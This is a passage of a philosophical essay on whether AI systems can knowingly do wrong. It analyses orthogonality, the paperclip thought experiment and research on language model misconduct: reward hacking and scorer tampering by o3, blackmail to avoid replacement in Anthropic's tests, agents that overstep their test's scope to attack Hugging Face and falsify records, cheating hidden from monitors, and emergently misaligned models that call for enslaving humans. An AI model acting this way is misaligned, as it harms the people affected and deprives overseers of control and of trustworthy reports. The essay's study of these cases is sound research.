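GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, made this dispute less hypothetical. Yudkowsky had written about a genie that is asked to get someone's mother away from the centre of a burning building and throws her out of it. GPT-4 seemed to have too much common sense to make that mistake, and some people concluded that MIRI had exaggerated the difficulty of alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want them to. According to Barnett, MIRI answered that it had always expected machines to understand human values, and that the hard part was making them care about them.

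Barnett accepts this, but argues that MIRI had also predicted trouble with specifying human values, which means producing a function that measures how good any outcome is. This is different from both understanding human values and caring about them. A machine that understood our values might not help us specify them, since it could lie or keep quiet. But when people asked GPT-4 whether an outcome was good or bad, it usually gave a sensible answer. Nate Soares of MIRI wrote in 2016 that safely extracting human preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". Barnett thinks GPT-4 was already fairly good at something like this, so MIRI should expect alignment to be easier than it once did.

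He also says that Bensinger's genie cares too much about its goal and pursues it exactly, whatever its makers intended, rather than ignoring its instructions. In a comment a year later, Barnett added that language models usually do what their users mean and don't take instructions too literally. This is good evidence against one old picture of how AI would go wrong. But Barnett says explicitly that he is not claiming GPT-4 cares about maximising human value, and a system could give good moral advice whether it cared or not.

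Yudkowsky and Soares renewed the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' summary of the book, they think engineers cannot directly give a model a desire to help people and can only reward outward signs of helpfulness, such as people's approval. This might produce some other drive that leads to the same behaviour during training. With more power, the model might satisfy that drive by drugging people into expressing happiness, or by pursuing something as different from human flourishing as sucralose is from sugar. Soares made a similar comparison to human evolution on the podcast Clearer Thinking when asked why today's helpful chatbots should not give us hope. In *From Model Training to Model Raising*, Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) say that models lack deep-rooted values partly because developers establish their core abilities before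 aligning them with human values. They propose building human values in from the start.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) replied to the book in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, and critics of the guise of the good also call that thesis unfalsifiable. If good behaviour always fits the hypothesis that an AI has a hidden alien drive, it is unclear what could count against the hypothesis. Better evidence is hard to get because, as *Giving AIs safe motivations* points out, we would need to know whether a powerful AI would turn down a real chance to take control, and we can't safely find out by giving it one. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* is more optimistic. It grants that alien motives are harder to predict, but suggests that a machine may not need human motives to be safe if strange drives already produce fairly good behaviour, including in situations unlike those in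 training.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the paperclip scenario as "highly unrealistic". It says the scenario assumes an absolute separation between intelligence and values, as does classical decision theory, which represents what an agent knows and what it prefers by independent variables. This is a fair warning against treating a convenient way of modelling agents as a discovery about them. But a machine could know what people value and want something else even if the separation weren't absolute, as the example of contraception shows.

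### Amoral, compulsive and perverse machines

The paperclip story leaves open how the machine regards what it does. An *amoral* machine knows that people would call destroying the town bad, but it has other aims and wants the paperclips. A *compulsive* machine counts the destruction as bad by its own standard, but something in it drives it to make the paperclips anyway. A *perverse* machine destroys the town because doing so is bad.

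We could try to tell the three machines apart by offering each a way to make just as many paperclips from scrap metal, at no extra cost. The amoral machine would have no objection. The compulsive machine would prefer the scrap metal by its own standard, and might even have asked its operators to lock it out of the town. The perverse machine would have no interest in the offer, because it would harm nobody.

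Bensinger's genie is an amoral machine. Its knowledge of human morality doesn't make it a counterexample to the guise of the good, because it may see its own aim as good. Like the swindler who regards honesty as other people's code, it may call the destruction of the town "wrong" and mean only that people condemn it.

It is still unclear what the machine finds desirable about paperclips. If it says that they are useful or pleasingly uniform, it has given a desirability characterisation, though a thin one. If it says only that they are paperclips, it has given none, like Anscombe's man who wants a saucer of mud. Bostrom's sand-counter raises the same problem. A defender of the guise of the good such as Tenenbaum could reply that in wanting paperclips the machine already takes them to be good, while Quinn might say that it only has a disposition to make them, like his man who turns on radios.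 The machine's moral knowledge makes no difference to this problem, because a machine that had never heard of morality and wanted paperclips for no further reason would be just as puzzling.

It is hard to describe a machine as compulsive if we attribute goals to AI systems on the basis of patterns in their behaviour, as Dung suggests we can. On that view, whatever a machine reliably brings about is its goal, which leaves little room for a machine driven to do what it judges bad. To call a machine compulsive, we would need evidence that it has a standard separate from that goal, for instance that it follows the standard in other situations or tries to stop itself. Bostrom also warns against thinking of a machine's goals as urges that tug at its will. People have good reason to fill out their tax returns, he says, but we would not normally say that they have a "drive" to do so.

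If such a machine existed, it might be a better counterexample than a person with a compulsion. Someone who washes her hands again and again at least sees some good in relieving the tension. A machine without feelings would have no tension to relieve, so if it went to great trouble to make paperclips it considered worthless, a defender of the guise of the good couldn't explain its behaviour that way. The defender would probably say that the machine has a fault and doesn't really want the paperclips. This reply may be more convincing for a machine than for a person, because we are used to machines that do things without wanting anything.

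Training a system to seek whatever people rate as worst might not make it perverse. The system could treat a low rating as its target, just as another system treats a high one, and count low-rated outcomes as good by its own standard. It would then be an amoral machine with cruel aims. To be perverse, it would have to count an outcome as bad by its own standard and want it for that reason, without seeing any good in it, even the kind that Anscombe's Satan sees in defiance.

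All of this assumes that a machine can want things. The essay *Desire homuncularism* describes large language models with a phrase from the philosopher Keith Frankish, "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning that they represent a great deal and want little or nothing. If this is right, a language model that knows what people value and doesn't care is not an amoralist in the usual sense, because an amoralist cares about other things. It also doesn't test the guise of the good, which doesn't apply to a system with no desires or intentions.

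### Would a machine that knew the good want it?

In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett describe an unspoken assumption that a more intelligent AI would also be more moral. The guise of the good may seem to support this assumption. If agents want only what they see as good, and a superintelligent machine would know what is good, we might expect it to want what is good.

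The inference fails because it relies on the converse thesis, that agents want whatever they see as good. A machine that wants only what it sees as good could still see some good in human happiness without wanting it. The inference also depends on equating the good with the moral good. Even a machine that wanted everything it saw as good might see good in convenience or uniformity and none in justice.

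A better argument uses only the guise of the good itself, in its judgment version:

1. An agent wants only what it judges to be good in some respect.
2. Paperclips, for their own sake, are not good in any respect.
3. A sufficiently intelligent agent would know this.
4. Therefore a sufficiently intelligent agent would not want paperclips for their own sake.

Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* considers the related possibility that a machine could go on wanting paperclips only if some defect kept it from realising how pointless they are, and that this defect would also limit its intelligence. A superintelligence paid to make paperclips would not need the defect. If so, the strong claim that wanting a strange thing never makes an agent worse at getting it would be false.

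The argument is valid, but its premises are open to doubt. Defenders of the appearance version reject the first, because paperclips could still seem good to a machine that judged them worthless. The third depends on what we mean by intelligence. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that a machine with general, human-like intelligence could ask whether its goals were sensible. Häggström (2021) defends the standard argument for AI risk against them in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. Dung replies that the machine might be able to reconsider its goal but have no motive to change it. That answers Müller and Cannon if wanting a goal doesn't depend on judging it good, but under premise 1 it does. So Dung's reply defeats this version of the argument only if Hume's theory of motivation, or something like it, is true.

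Even if the argument succeeds, it rules out only goals that have nothing good about them, and many dangerous goals have something good about them. A machine that turned the town into a giant computer to prove theorems would be pursuing knowledge. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes an AI that has all our desires except the desire for novelty, and fills the future with endless repetitions of the same "best" day. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect this to happen, but such an AI could see real good in what it wants and still bring about a disaster.

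### What Velleman and Setiya would add

Velleman argues that people can want what they see as worthless, and Setiya argues that they can act on reasons they think count for nothing. Someone convinced by these critics of the guise of the good may be tempted to infer that perhaps a machine of any intelligence could want anything.

But Velleman and Setiya show at most that a desire or a reason for acting need not carry a favourable value judgment. This removes one obstacle to orthogonality without proving it, and there might be other obstacles even if desires involve no evaluation. Perhaps nobody can understand suffering well without coming to care about it a little, or perhaps the training that produces general intelligence also produces certain goals. Velleman's own theory limits desire without appealing to evaluation, since it holds that an agent can desire only what seems attainable.

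Orthogonality does not depend on Velleman and Setiya being right, either. If a machine can see paperclips as good, it can want them even if the guise of the good is true. A defender of that view can therefore be just as worried about such a machine as Velleman would be. They would disagree only about whether the machine has to see its aim as good, which makes little difference to the danger facing the people in the town.

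### Moral facts that motivate

The moral question needs different premises. One is moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths, which don't depend on what anyone thinks. *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* argues that an AI able to take over the world would have to know some mathematics, and that if it could discover mathematical facts, it could discover moral ones too. If so, the machine would know that destroying the town is wrong, but it might still not care. Motivational internalism is supposed to close this gap between knowing and caring by tying sincere moral judgment to motivation.

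Dung, who attributes this argument to Häggström, notes that its premises are fairly popular. In a 2020 survey, about 65% of philosophers who specialise in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism. About 41% did the same for internalism, and about 45% for the opposite view. But Dung thinks realists are more likely to reject internalism, so we can't assume that many accept both premises.

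Dung grants the argument a strong version of internalism and still thinks it fails. Internalists don't deny that someone can talk correctly about right and wrong and be completely unmoved. They say that this apparent amoralist isn't making real moral judgments, perhaps because he uses "wrong" only to mean what other people call wrong. Similarly, if a machine says that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, internalism implies only that it wasn't sincerely judging killing to be wrong, which Dung calls "not comforting."

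Bostrom anticipates the objection that the machine would then lack some moral knowledge, and so could not be intelligent in every way. He allows that moral facts might motivate anyone who fully understands them, but says that a machine could be excellent at planning without the faculty this understanding requires. *The domain of orthogonality* claims instead that self-motivating moral truths would rule out many of the combinations of intelligence and goals Bostrom has in mind. That depends on whether a machine could become very good at planning without fully understanding morality. Internalism doesn't settle this, because it connects moral judgment to motivation, not planning to moral judgment.

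The motivation that internalism requires may also be too weak to save the town. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) defines internalism as requiring "at least a minimal motivation". A machine could meet this requirement by being slightly reluctant to destroy the town, and still destroy it because it wanted paperclips much more. To conclude that the machine would spare the town, we would have to add that moral motivation outweighs other desires, and few internalists believe that it always does, even in people.

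### What psychopathy can tell us

Psychopaths may be real examples of people who know what is wrong and don't care, and Dung mentions them as possible amoralists. If they make the same moral judgments as everyone else but have no motivation to follow them, they count against internalism. Like the swindler, they would not be counterexamples to the guise of the good.

However, Peter Railton draws nearly the opposite lesson from psychopathy. According to Dung, Railton points to evidence that psychopaths have cognitive deficits, and suggests that learning to respond to moral considerations and learning to respond to evidence may depend on each other. If so, an AI with high general intelligence might become sensitive to moral considerations by default, and engineers could not easily remove this sensitivity without damaging its other abilities. Railton doesn't claim that every possible superintelligence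 would be moral.

If psychopaths have deficits that affect their understanding of morality, they are not clear examples of knowing without caring. Correct answers to moral questions would not prove that they understand morality, because people can learn which answers others expect, and an offender who hopes for release has a good reason to give them. Their answers about unfamiliar cases would be better evidence, because they could not rely on what they had heard others say. If they still drew the distinctions that other people draw, but were unmoved by them, it would be harder to deny that they understood.

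We also can't be sure how much psychopathy in humans shows about machines. Perhaps children come to understand other people partly by caring about them, so that a child who cares less also learns less. A language model learns from text, much of it written by people who do care, and may pick up their moral distinctions without developing the way a child does. Dung similarly says that intelligence and final goals might be independent in AI systems even if they are not in people.

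## Language models that call an act wrong and do it

Some language models have done things that they describe, when asked, as going against what people wanted. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, describes several clear examples in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). It gave models programming and research tasks that a program scored automatically. Some models got very high scores by tampering with the scoring program or by finding the answers it used. This is called reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way the designers did not intend.

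For one task, o3, an OpenAI model, was asked to write a fast program for a calculation. Its program looked up the correct answer, which the scorer had already computed, returned it, and kept the scorer from timing the work properly. METR asked o3 ten times whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time. On some other tasks where it reward hacked, however, o3 reliably answered that its conduct was in line with the user's wishes.

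Telling o3 not to cheat hardly helped. METR ran one task 20 times with each of four added instructions. When METR told o3 to solve the task the intended way, or not to cheat, o3 still planned to cheat in most runs. When METR presented the work as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences, o3 cheated in 14 of 20 runs. The people who tried METR's tasks earned more for better scores, but METR knew of only one who had done anything similar.

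The ten answers of "no" are weaker evidence than they seem, because o3 was agreeing that the user would not want the plan, which it could do without judging that the plan was wrong or that another would have been better. METR also suggests that models may treat a test as a game in which unconventional solutions are part of the challenge. This is less likely in the version with the scientists, though METR expected the model to notice that the story was contrived.

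### Simulated companies

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested more serious misconduct in its 2025 study "Agentic Misalignment". According to the highlights in beSpacific's *Agentic Misalignment*, Anthropic put 16 models from several developers into imaginary companies, where they could read sensitive information and send emails on their own. Each model had a harmless business goal, but the company then planned to replace it with a newer model or took a new direction that conflicted with its goal. Models from every developer sometimes acted against the company when they had no other way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals.

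The best-known scenario involves blackmail. Willison, in *Agentic Misalignment*, quotes an earlier version from the Claude 4 system card, the testing report Anthropic published with the model. Claude Opus 4 had access to emails implying that a new system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. It often tried to blackmail the engineer by threatening to reveal the affair. In the later study, some models wrote ethical objections in their reasoning before doing something harmful.

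A model that sincerely judged blackmail wrong could still have seen some good in it, since blackmail would keep the model running or let it finish its work. Anthropic's scenarios also gave the models no harmless way to get the same result, so the scenarios cannot show whether the models would have preferred one.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An AI agent is a language model that carries out a long task on a computer by itself. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages, and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents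 involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

The test allowed each agent to attack one target program through one specified weakness. Many agents had tasks that turned out to be impossible this way, and they began looking for ways to deceive the program they believed would grade them. They hoped to find information about that program at Hugging Face.

METR used AI classifiers on samples of 10 to 30 transcripts to check whether the agents thought the attack was part of their task. Agents often wrote that it was not, and METR saw no agent conclude that it was. One wrote that the user "only authorizes target server". Some questioned whether taking part was ethical. One of these decided the activity was malicious and stayed out of it, and another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but kept using credentials it had no right to use. Such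 hesitation rarely limited what the agents did. In all the transcripts, METR found only three to six examples of an agent considering whether to alert a human.

One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then gave its reasons for carrying on: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

These findings are preliminary. The transcripts were too long for METR's investigators to read through, so they relied on AI systems that sometimes made mistakes. The agents also falsified small parts of the record of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts, although they did not seem inclined to falsify their reasoning.

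### Correct calculations and greedy choices

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied a much simpler conflict between reasoning and choice. They gave Gemma2 27B, a medium-sized model from Google, 50 presses in a game with a set of buttons, each of which paid out random amounts around its own unknown average. To do well, the model had to keep pressing buttons that had paid well but also try others in case they paid better. One standard method is to give each button a value, its average payout so far plus an uncertainty bonus that shrinks as that button is pressed more often, and then press the button with the highest value.

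The researchers told the model to write out this method, calculate the values and act on them. Its calculations identified the right button 87% of the time. When they did, the model pressed that button only 21% of the time and instead chose the best of the buttons it had already tried 58% of the time (64% according to the paper's introduction).

Working out what a method recommends is different from judging that one had better do it, as a gambler may calculate what a betting system recommends and not trust it. So the model may not have shown weakness of will, even though the familiar button looks like a temptation. The model also did much better when the researchers had it try every button first, nearly matching the standard method. Its main trouble therefore seems to have been with trying new buttons, and it could act on what it knew once it had tried them all. In any case, choosing a button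 that gives a smaller reward is not a moral wrong.

### Applying akrasia to language models

*The Seeds of Scheming* (Yang, 2025) argues that language models suffer from akrasia because they know scheming is wrong and do it anyway. A model schemes when it pretends to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. Yang asked 11 leading models whether scheming was the best course of action "all things considered", and all 11 rejected it. In an earlier study by OpenAI and the research group Apollo Research, which included four of these models, many models had shown signs of scheming in controlled tests.

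This evidence comes from two studies, one of what models say about scheming in general and one of what they do in particular situations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Weakness of Will*, philosophers who discuss weakness of will generally have individual actions in mind. A politician who condemns lying and tells a lie a month later may have decided that this lie was justified. To find akrasia, Yang would need a model that judged a particular deception worse than honesty and chose the deception.

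Yang also tested whether models abandon correct answers under pressure, using 132 questions such as what the capital of France is. The pressure could be a claim that many people say it is London. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, kept at least 99% of its correct answers when Yang reworded the questions, but only 83 to 88% under pressure. Yang calls the test far too simple. It also doesn't distinguish akrasia, in which a person still holds the judgment she acts against, from being talked out of a true belief.

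Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, discusses a conflict between beliefs. An agent is epistemically akratic if it believes something while also believing that this belief is unjustified. In Agolli's example, an agent correctly works out that a piece of software has a security flaw. A highly reliable evaluator warns it that investigations like this one usually go wrong, but this time the warning is misleading. The agent accepts that its conclusion is unjustified but keeps believing it.

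Agolli argues that this can be a sign of competence, because the process that decides which conclusions the agent keeps may respond to signs of good reasoning that its self-assessment cannot use. Something similar could happen with actions. If a model that had learned to call any disobedience wrong refused an order to help with a fraud, it would be doing what it calls wrong, but its conduct would be better than its verdict. For the agents that attacked Hugging Face, the verdict was clearly the better guide, but we can't infer that from the conflict alone.

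### Crediting a model with a verdict

We can look for a model's verdict in its answers to questions, its written reasoning and its internal activity. Its answers are the easiest evidence to collect, but training encourages models to give answers that people approve of. METR notes that models claim they would never reward hack, and then do it. The question may also prompt a verdict that the model did not hold while planning. If o3 judged that a plan was against the user's wishes only when METR asked, it did not act against its own verdict. However, o3 gave different answers about different tasks, which is some evidence that it was not just agreeing with a suspicious questioner.

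Written reasoning is better evidence of what a model represents at the time, because the model produces it before it acts. But it can be wrong about what drove the output, since models sometimes follow a clue in a question without mentioning it. In a progress report, METR (2025) found that the reasoning was much more revealing when the model had to reason in writing to use a clue. In those cases, it almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to tell that the model was using the clue.

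The attack on Hugging Face was complicated, so the agents' reasoning probably shows a good deal about their plans, but it may show less about their scruples. An agent has to write out a difficult plan to carry it out, but it does not need to write down an objection it is going to ignore. The agent may therefore have represented the act as wrong even if no objection appears in its reasoning. An objection that does appear may be a phrase the model learned from human writing, with no effect on what it did.

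Researchers can also train a probe, a simple classifier that detects some property in a model's internal activity, such as whether the model is dealing with something forbidden. A probe could find a sign of this even when the model has written nothing about it. But Agolli distinguishes information that a system contains, which an observer could in principle recover from its internal states, from information that shapes its conclusions and information that shapes its judgments about itself. A successful probe shows only that the model contains the information. To show that the model uses it, researchers would have to alter the internal signal and see whether the model's choices change.

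Another problem is that all three kinds of evidence may show only that the model represents an act as something *people* forbid, as the swindler represents fraud. We have better reason to think a verdict is the model's own when it changes what the model does. During the July incident, one agent asked the others whether it should email the owner of a private dataset to request access. Another vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating people to get past security), and the first agent complied. So the agents' verdicts affected what they did at least occasionally.

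### Crediting a model with a desire

Showing that a model has a desire requires different evidence. If a desire is a disposition to act, the July agents seem to have wanted to deceive the grader. They tried other methods when one failed, and some passed on their notes when their own runs were about to end. If a desire is a disposition to feel pleasure, the evidence that they had one is much weaker. Agents wrote excited remarks when they made a discovery, but a model can produce such remarks without feeling anything.

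The agents' reasoning also contains something like the sign of desire that Scanlon describes, which is repeated attention to considerations in favour of the thing wanted. METR had AI systems classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. The systems classified 97 as hoping to get access to the grader or information about it, and 21 as wanting to help the other agents. METR did not have time to check these figures carefully, but the figures suggest that most of the agents represented the attack as useful for something.

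### Four readings of one run

The agent that wrote "We should continue" concluded that it should carry on, which doesn't fit weakness of will, where an agent judges it better to stop but carries on anyway. It treated the limits of its task as one consideration among several, and decided that others outweighed them. In METR's examples of ethical hesitation, the agents either held back in some way or found a reason to go on. None of them concluded that it ought to stop and then ignored that conclusion.

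Perhaps the agent was instead following a trained habit, like the man who turns on radios. A model that scored well by cheating during reinforcement learning may come to cheat whenever it can. The reasons it writes down would then make no difference to what it does. This would fit o3's behaviour in one task, where it often tried to read answers that METR had not provided. METR thought training might have instilled this. In a simpler example, Schmied and colleagues showed a small version of Gemma2 a history in which one button appeared again and again. The model chose that button 96% of the time, even if the button gave low rewards.

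A third possibility is that the agent had an aim it saw as good, such as passing the test or helping the other agents, and that this aim overrode the limits of its task. It would then resemble the amoral machine that makes paperclips out of a town. This reading fits the agent's own explanation, and some of what other agents did supports it. One of the leading agents seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face when it found no connection with the programs it wanted to replace. We would expect this if it wanted the attack only as a means, though METR cannot rule out that its run was ending. Other agents sacrificed their own chances of passing to get information for the rest, so a habit of seeking a high score for oneself cannot explain everything the agents did. But according to one researcher, training had also taught the agents to cooperate in some situations, so they may have had more than one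 habit.

Finally, the agent may have had no desires. A language model learns to continue texts, and this one may have produced what a determined hacker would write and do next, much as an actor can condemn murder in one scene and pretend to commit one in the next. There would then be no conflict between a judgment and a desire. Hugging Face would still have been harmed, because some of the text was commands to real computers.

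On the first three readings, the agent may have seen some good in the attack. If it did, it is no more a counterexample to the guise of the good than the akratic smoker who enjoys her cigarette. If it saw none and acted from habit, then the question, as with the radio man, is whether a bare disposition is a desire at all.

### Telling the readings apart

As with the paperclip machines and the scrap metal, researchers could offer an agent a permitted way to pass the test, one as easy as cheating. A weak-willed agent should prefer it and one with an overriding aim should have no objection to it, but one with a habit of cheating would probably keep cheating whenever it saw an opportunity. Neither Anthropic's scenarios nor the impossible tasks in July allowed this comparison.

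Researchers could also test this by asking the agent beforehand whether it wants them to close the loophole. A smoker who knows her own weakness may ask a friend to hide her cigarettes, and a weak-willed agent might accept the offer for the same reason. An agent that cares more about passing than about the rules should refuse. Since a model may accept merely because that is the approved answer, accepting should require it to give up something, such as part of its time for the task.

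Researchers can also rewrite a model's reasoning partway through and let it continue, which they can't do with a person. They could change "We should continue" to "We should stop". If the model then stopped, its written conclusion was probably guiding it. If it carried on, that would be evidence of weakness of will or habit. To distinguish these, the researchers could convince the model that its score no longer counted, which would remove the temptation but might leave a habit in place.

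The last reading is the hardest to test. If a small change in a prompt's wording gave the model a different aim, the aim would seem to belong to the character it was playing. We would have more reason to say that the model wanted something if it pursued the same aim in different roles and by different means. o3 kept cheating under several different instructions, which is slight evidence of a stable aim or habit, but it did so on a single task. Someone who thinks that desire requires feeling would not accept any of this as evidence of desire, because they disagree about what a desire is.

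An agent's training history would also help. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to find out whether they can trace misbehaviour to particular reinforcement learning runs. METR did not examine how the behaviour arose in training in its August report. But finding such a run would not by itself favour the habit reading, because training can also give a model aims, as a person's upbringing can.

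Developers might try to remove the conflict by rewarding a model whenever its verdicts and its conduct agree. Agolli warns that an agent can reach this agreement by making its self-assessment worse. A model that cheats and calls it cheating could earn the reward by no longer cheating, or just by no longer calling it cheating. METR worries similarly that if a model is penalised whenever a monitor catches it cheating, it may learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses and to leave the cheating out of its written reasoning.

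## Language models that turn malicious after narrow training

The agents that attacked Hugging Face mostly seem to have been trying to get past a test, and little of their output resembles the speeches of Milton's Satan. A closer machine parallel to him is emergent misalignment, in which a language model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour becomes harmful more broadly. Jan Betley and colleagues found it by accident and reported it in "Emergent Misalignment" (2025). They fine-tuned several language models, giving the finished models further training to write insecure code. Some of these models then produced text recommending crimes, praising Nazis and declaring that AI should enslave humans, in conversations unrelated to code.

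### The insecure-code experiment

The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* describes the training data as 6,000 coding examples in which the answer contained a security hole without warning the user. The researchers then asked the models open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck or what they would do as ruler of the world. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a smaller model from Alibaba.

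How often the models gave harmful answers depended on the question. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, report a rate of 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked because they brought out interesting behaviour, but only 6% on the 48 questions they had registered in advance. On the question about ruling the world, the rate was about half, according to the blogger thezvi in *On Emergent Misalignment*. Smaller models had given harmful answers less often in earlier work. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports that only 6% of their answers were misaligned and 69% were coherent, and that new training data raised these figures to 40% and 99%. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), the new data consisted of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and advice about extreme sports.

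Replications with insecure code have had mixed results. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o. They also trained 12 open-weight models, but only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters, turned malicious in both training runs. The malice also appeared late in training. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the coding task after 8 of 40 training steps and still showed no sign of malice. So a model can learn to write insecure code without turning malicious. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that a single rate of misalignment can hide which behaviours have changed and can make a loss of ability look like a change in conduct.

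### The same code, asked for and not asked for

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two control datasets on which Betley and colleagues trained other models. One contained secure code. The other contained the same insecure code as the original dataset, but the user asked for it and gave a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a computer security class. Neither set of models became broadly misaligned.

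The comparison matters because the model does the same thing in both kinds of training, and only the apparent wrongness of doing it differs. Giving a student a faulty program to study is helpful, but slipping the same program to a customer is a betrayal. If the model becomes more widely malicious only after training on the betrayal, then it has learned something about the moral character of what it was doing.

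This resembles the test of asking whether Augustine would still have wanted the pears if the owner had left them out for anyone. But the boy chooses whether to steal. The model does not choose its training data, and the controls tell us what it learned from writing the code, not why it wrote it. Two explanations fit what it learned:

- Training on harmful code gave the model an attraction to the bad as bad. The harmless version gave it no such attraction, because there was nothing bad in it.
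- The model inferred what kind of character would write such code. Someone who secretly endangers a customer is probably malicious in other ways, whereas someone who helps a teacher is probably not.

Both explanations predict that the harmless version will do no harm, so the control cannot show which is correct. It rules out only the idea that insecure code always has this effect.

Later work also made this control less clear-cut. Dubiński and colleagues retested models trained on the requested code, adding words about preparing a class and having a legitimate purpose to each question. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, but almost none to the plain questions. GPT-4o reached only 0.3%, and models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers to either version. So in GPT-4.1, the harmless purpose had limited the malice to certain contexts but didn't prevent it. This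 is awkward for both explanations, because a reminder of the innocent purpose should bring out innocent behaviour. Perhaps the model learned to treat talk of a "legitimate purpose" as a cover story.

### Cheating with permission

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that reward hacking could cause emergent misalignment during the kind of reinforcement learning the company uses to make its products. As Dubiński and colleagues report, further training on ordinary conversations left a model that still misbehaved in some contexts. But Anthropic found that the misalignment spread much less when an "inoculation prompt" told the model during training that reward hacking was allowed. This resembles the control with the class on computer security, because the model still cheats but no longer breaks a rule by doing so.

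*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, an earlier OpenAI study by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), found a narrower effect. A model that had learned to cheat on real programming problems scored 0% on the main test for misalignment, but it became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight. A cheat might do these things to keep cheating, so they resemble Satan's conduct less than the talk of enslaving humanity does.

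Dubiński and colleagues found that the wording of an inoculation prompt often mattered more than its meaning, although the meaning should matter if permission works by removing the wrongness of an act. They trained a model on 90 examples of harmless personal answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as its favourite composer. Without inoculation, the model said its name was Hitler 31% of the time when a question had the same unusual format as the examples. Training it again with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing mostly stopped the Hitler answers, but they came back almost every time when the instruction was present. In some runs, they also came back at substantial rates when the model was told *never* to adopt an unexpected character.

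If a model is responding to what is permitted, an opposite instruction should have the opposite effect. Here the two instructions had similar effects because they shared some words. Anthropic's training differs from these experiments because its models learn from answers they wrote themselves and reason in writing before they answer. Dubiński and colleagues tried to imitate the first of these conditions by training GPT-4.1 to tell obvious lies, with an inoculation prompt that described the lying. When the prompt was repeated after training, the model gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time if it had written the lies itself and 21.6% of the time if another model had. Permission may therefore have a larger effect under Anthropic's conditions, but it is not clear that it works by changing what the model takes to be wrong.

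### Characters inside the model

Wang and colleagues found more direct evidence for the explanation from character. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many simpler components called features. They looked for features that became more active after GPT-4o had learned to give bad advice or write insecure code. The most important one, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in the original training text. Strengthening it in an ordinary GPT-4o made the model give malicious answers in the style of a comic villain, and weakening it in the misaligned models reduced the malice.

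They suggest that a language model learns to imitate many kinds of people from the text it first trains on. If it is then trained to give bad advice, an easy way to do so is to imitate a bad person, and it takes on the rest of that person's behaviour too. Before answering, some of their reasoning models wrote about responding as a "bad boy". *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) supports this by showing that training data which display a character's dispositions spread misalignment further than data which merely contain wrong advice.

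Another control separates character from wrongness better than the class on computer security does. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) placed harmful answers in a model's prompt instead of training it further. Such prompts can also make a model misbehave on unrelated questions. The researchers presented the same answers either as examples of behaviour for the model to continue or as evidence about somebody else, and this difference strongly affected how far the misbehaviour spread. An inference about one's own character would depend on who had done the bad thing, while an attraction to the bad as bad would not obviously do so.

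The variety of the misbehaviour is also evidence against explaining it by a single attraction to badness. Strengthening the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more crimes but did not make it get more facts wrong, whereas strengthening a sarcasm feature did. Tenenbaum noted that Satan is not drawn to bad food or bad music. The features likewise seem to correspond to particular kinds of unpleasant person, each with different faults.

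One result points the other way. Anders Woodruff reported in 2025 that a model could become misaligned after training only on unpopular tastes. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) prints an example from this data in which the model's reply expresses a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Although the model seems to connect bad music with evil, the tastes in the data were unpopular, which is not the same as bad, and some people make a point of liking what everyone else dislikes. The model may have inferred that it was playing a contrarian and then produced the opinions a contrarian would be likely to have.

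### What the models praise

If a misaligned model is like Satan, it could resemble Anscombe's Satan, who sees freedom in evil, or Velleman's, who sees nothing good in it. The published answers mostly sound like Anscombe's. Quanta Magazine reports that one of Betley's models, asked for three philosophical thoughts, told a researcher that AIs are superior to humans, should enslave them and should rule the world. This is a claim to a right to rule, and someone who claims a right sees some reason in favor of what he wants. Asked for its wish, the model said it wished it could kill humans who were dangerous to it, because this would keep it safe and "allow me to function freely". Safety and freedom are plainly goods. This answer is less perverse than Satan's speech, because Satan wants to do evil, whereas the model seems to want protection and to regard killing as a means to it.

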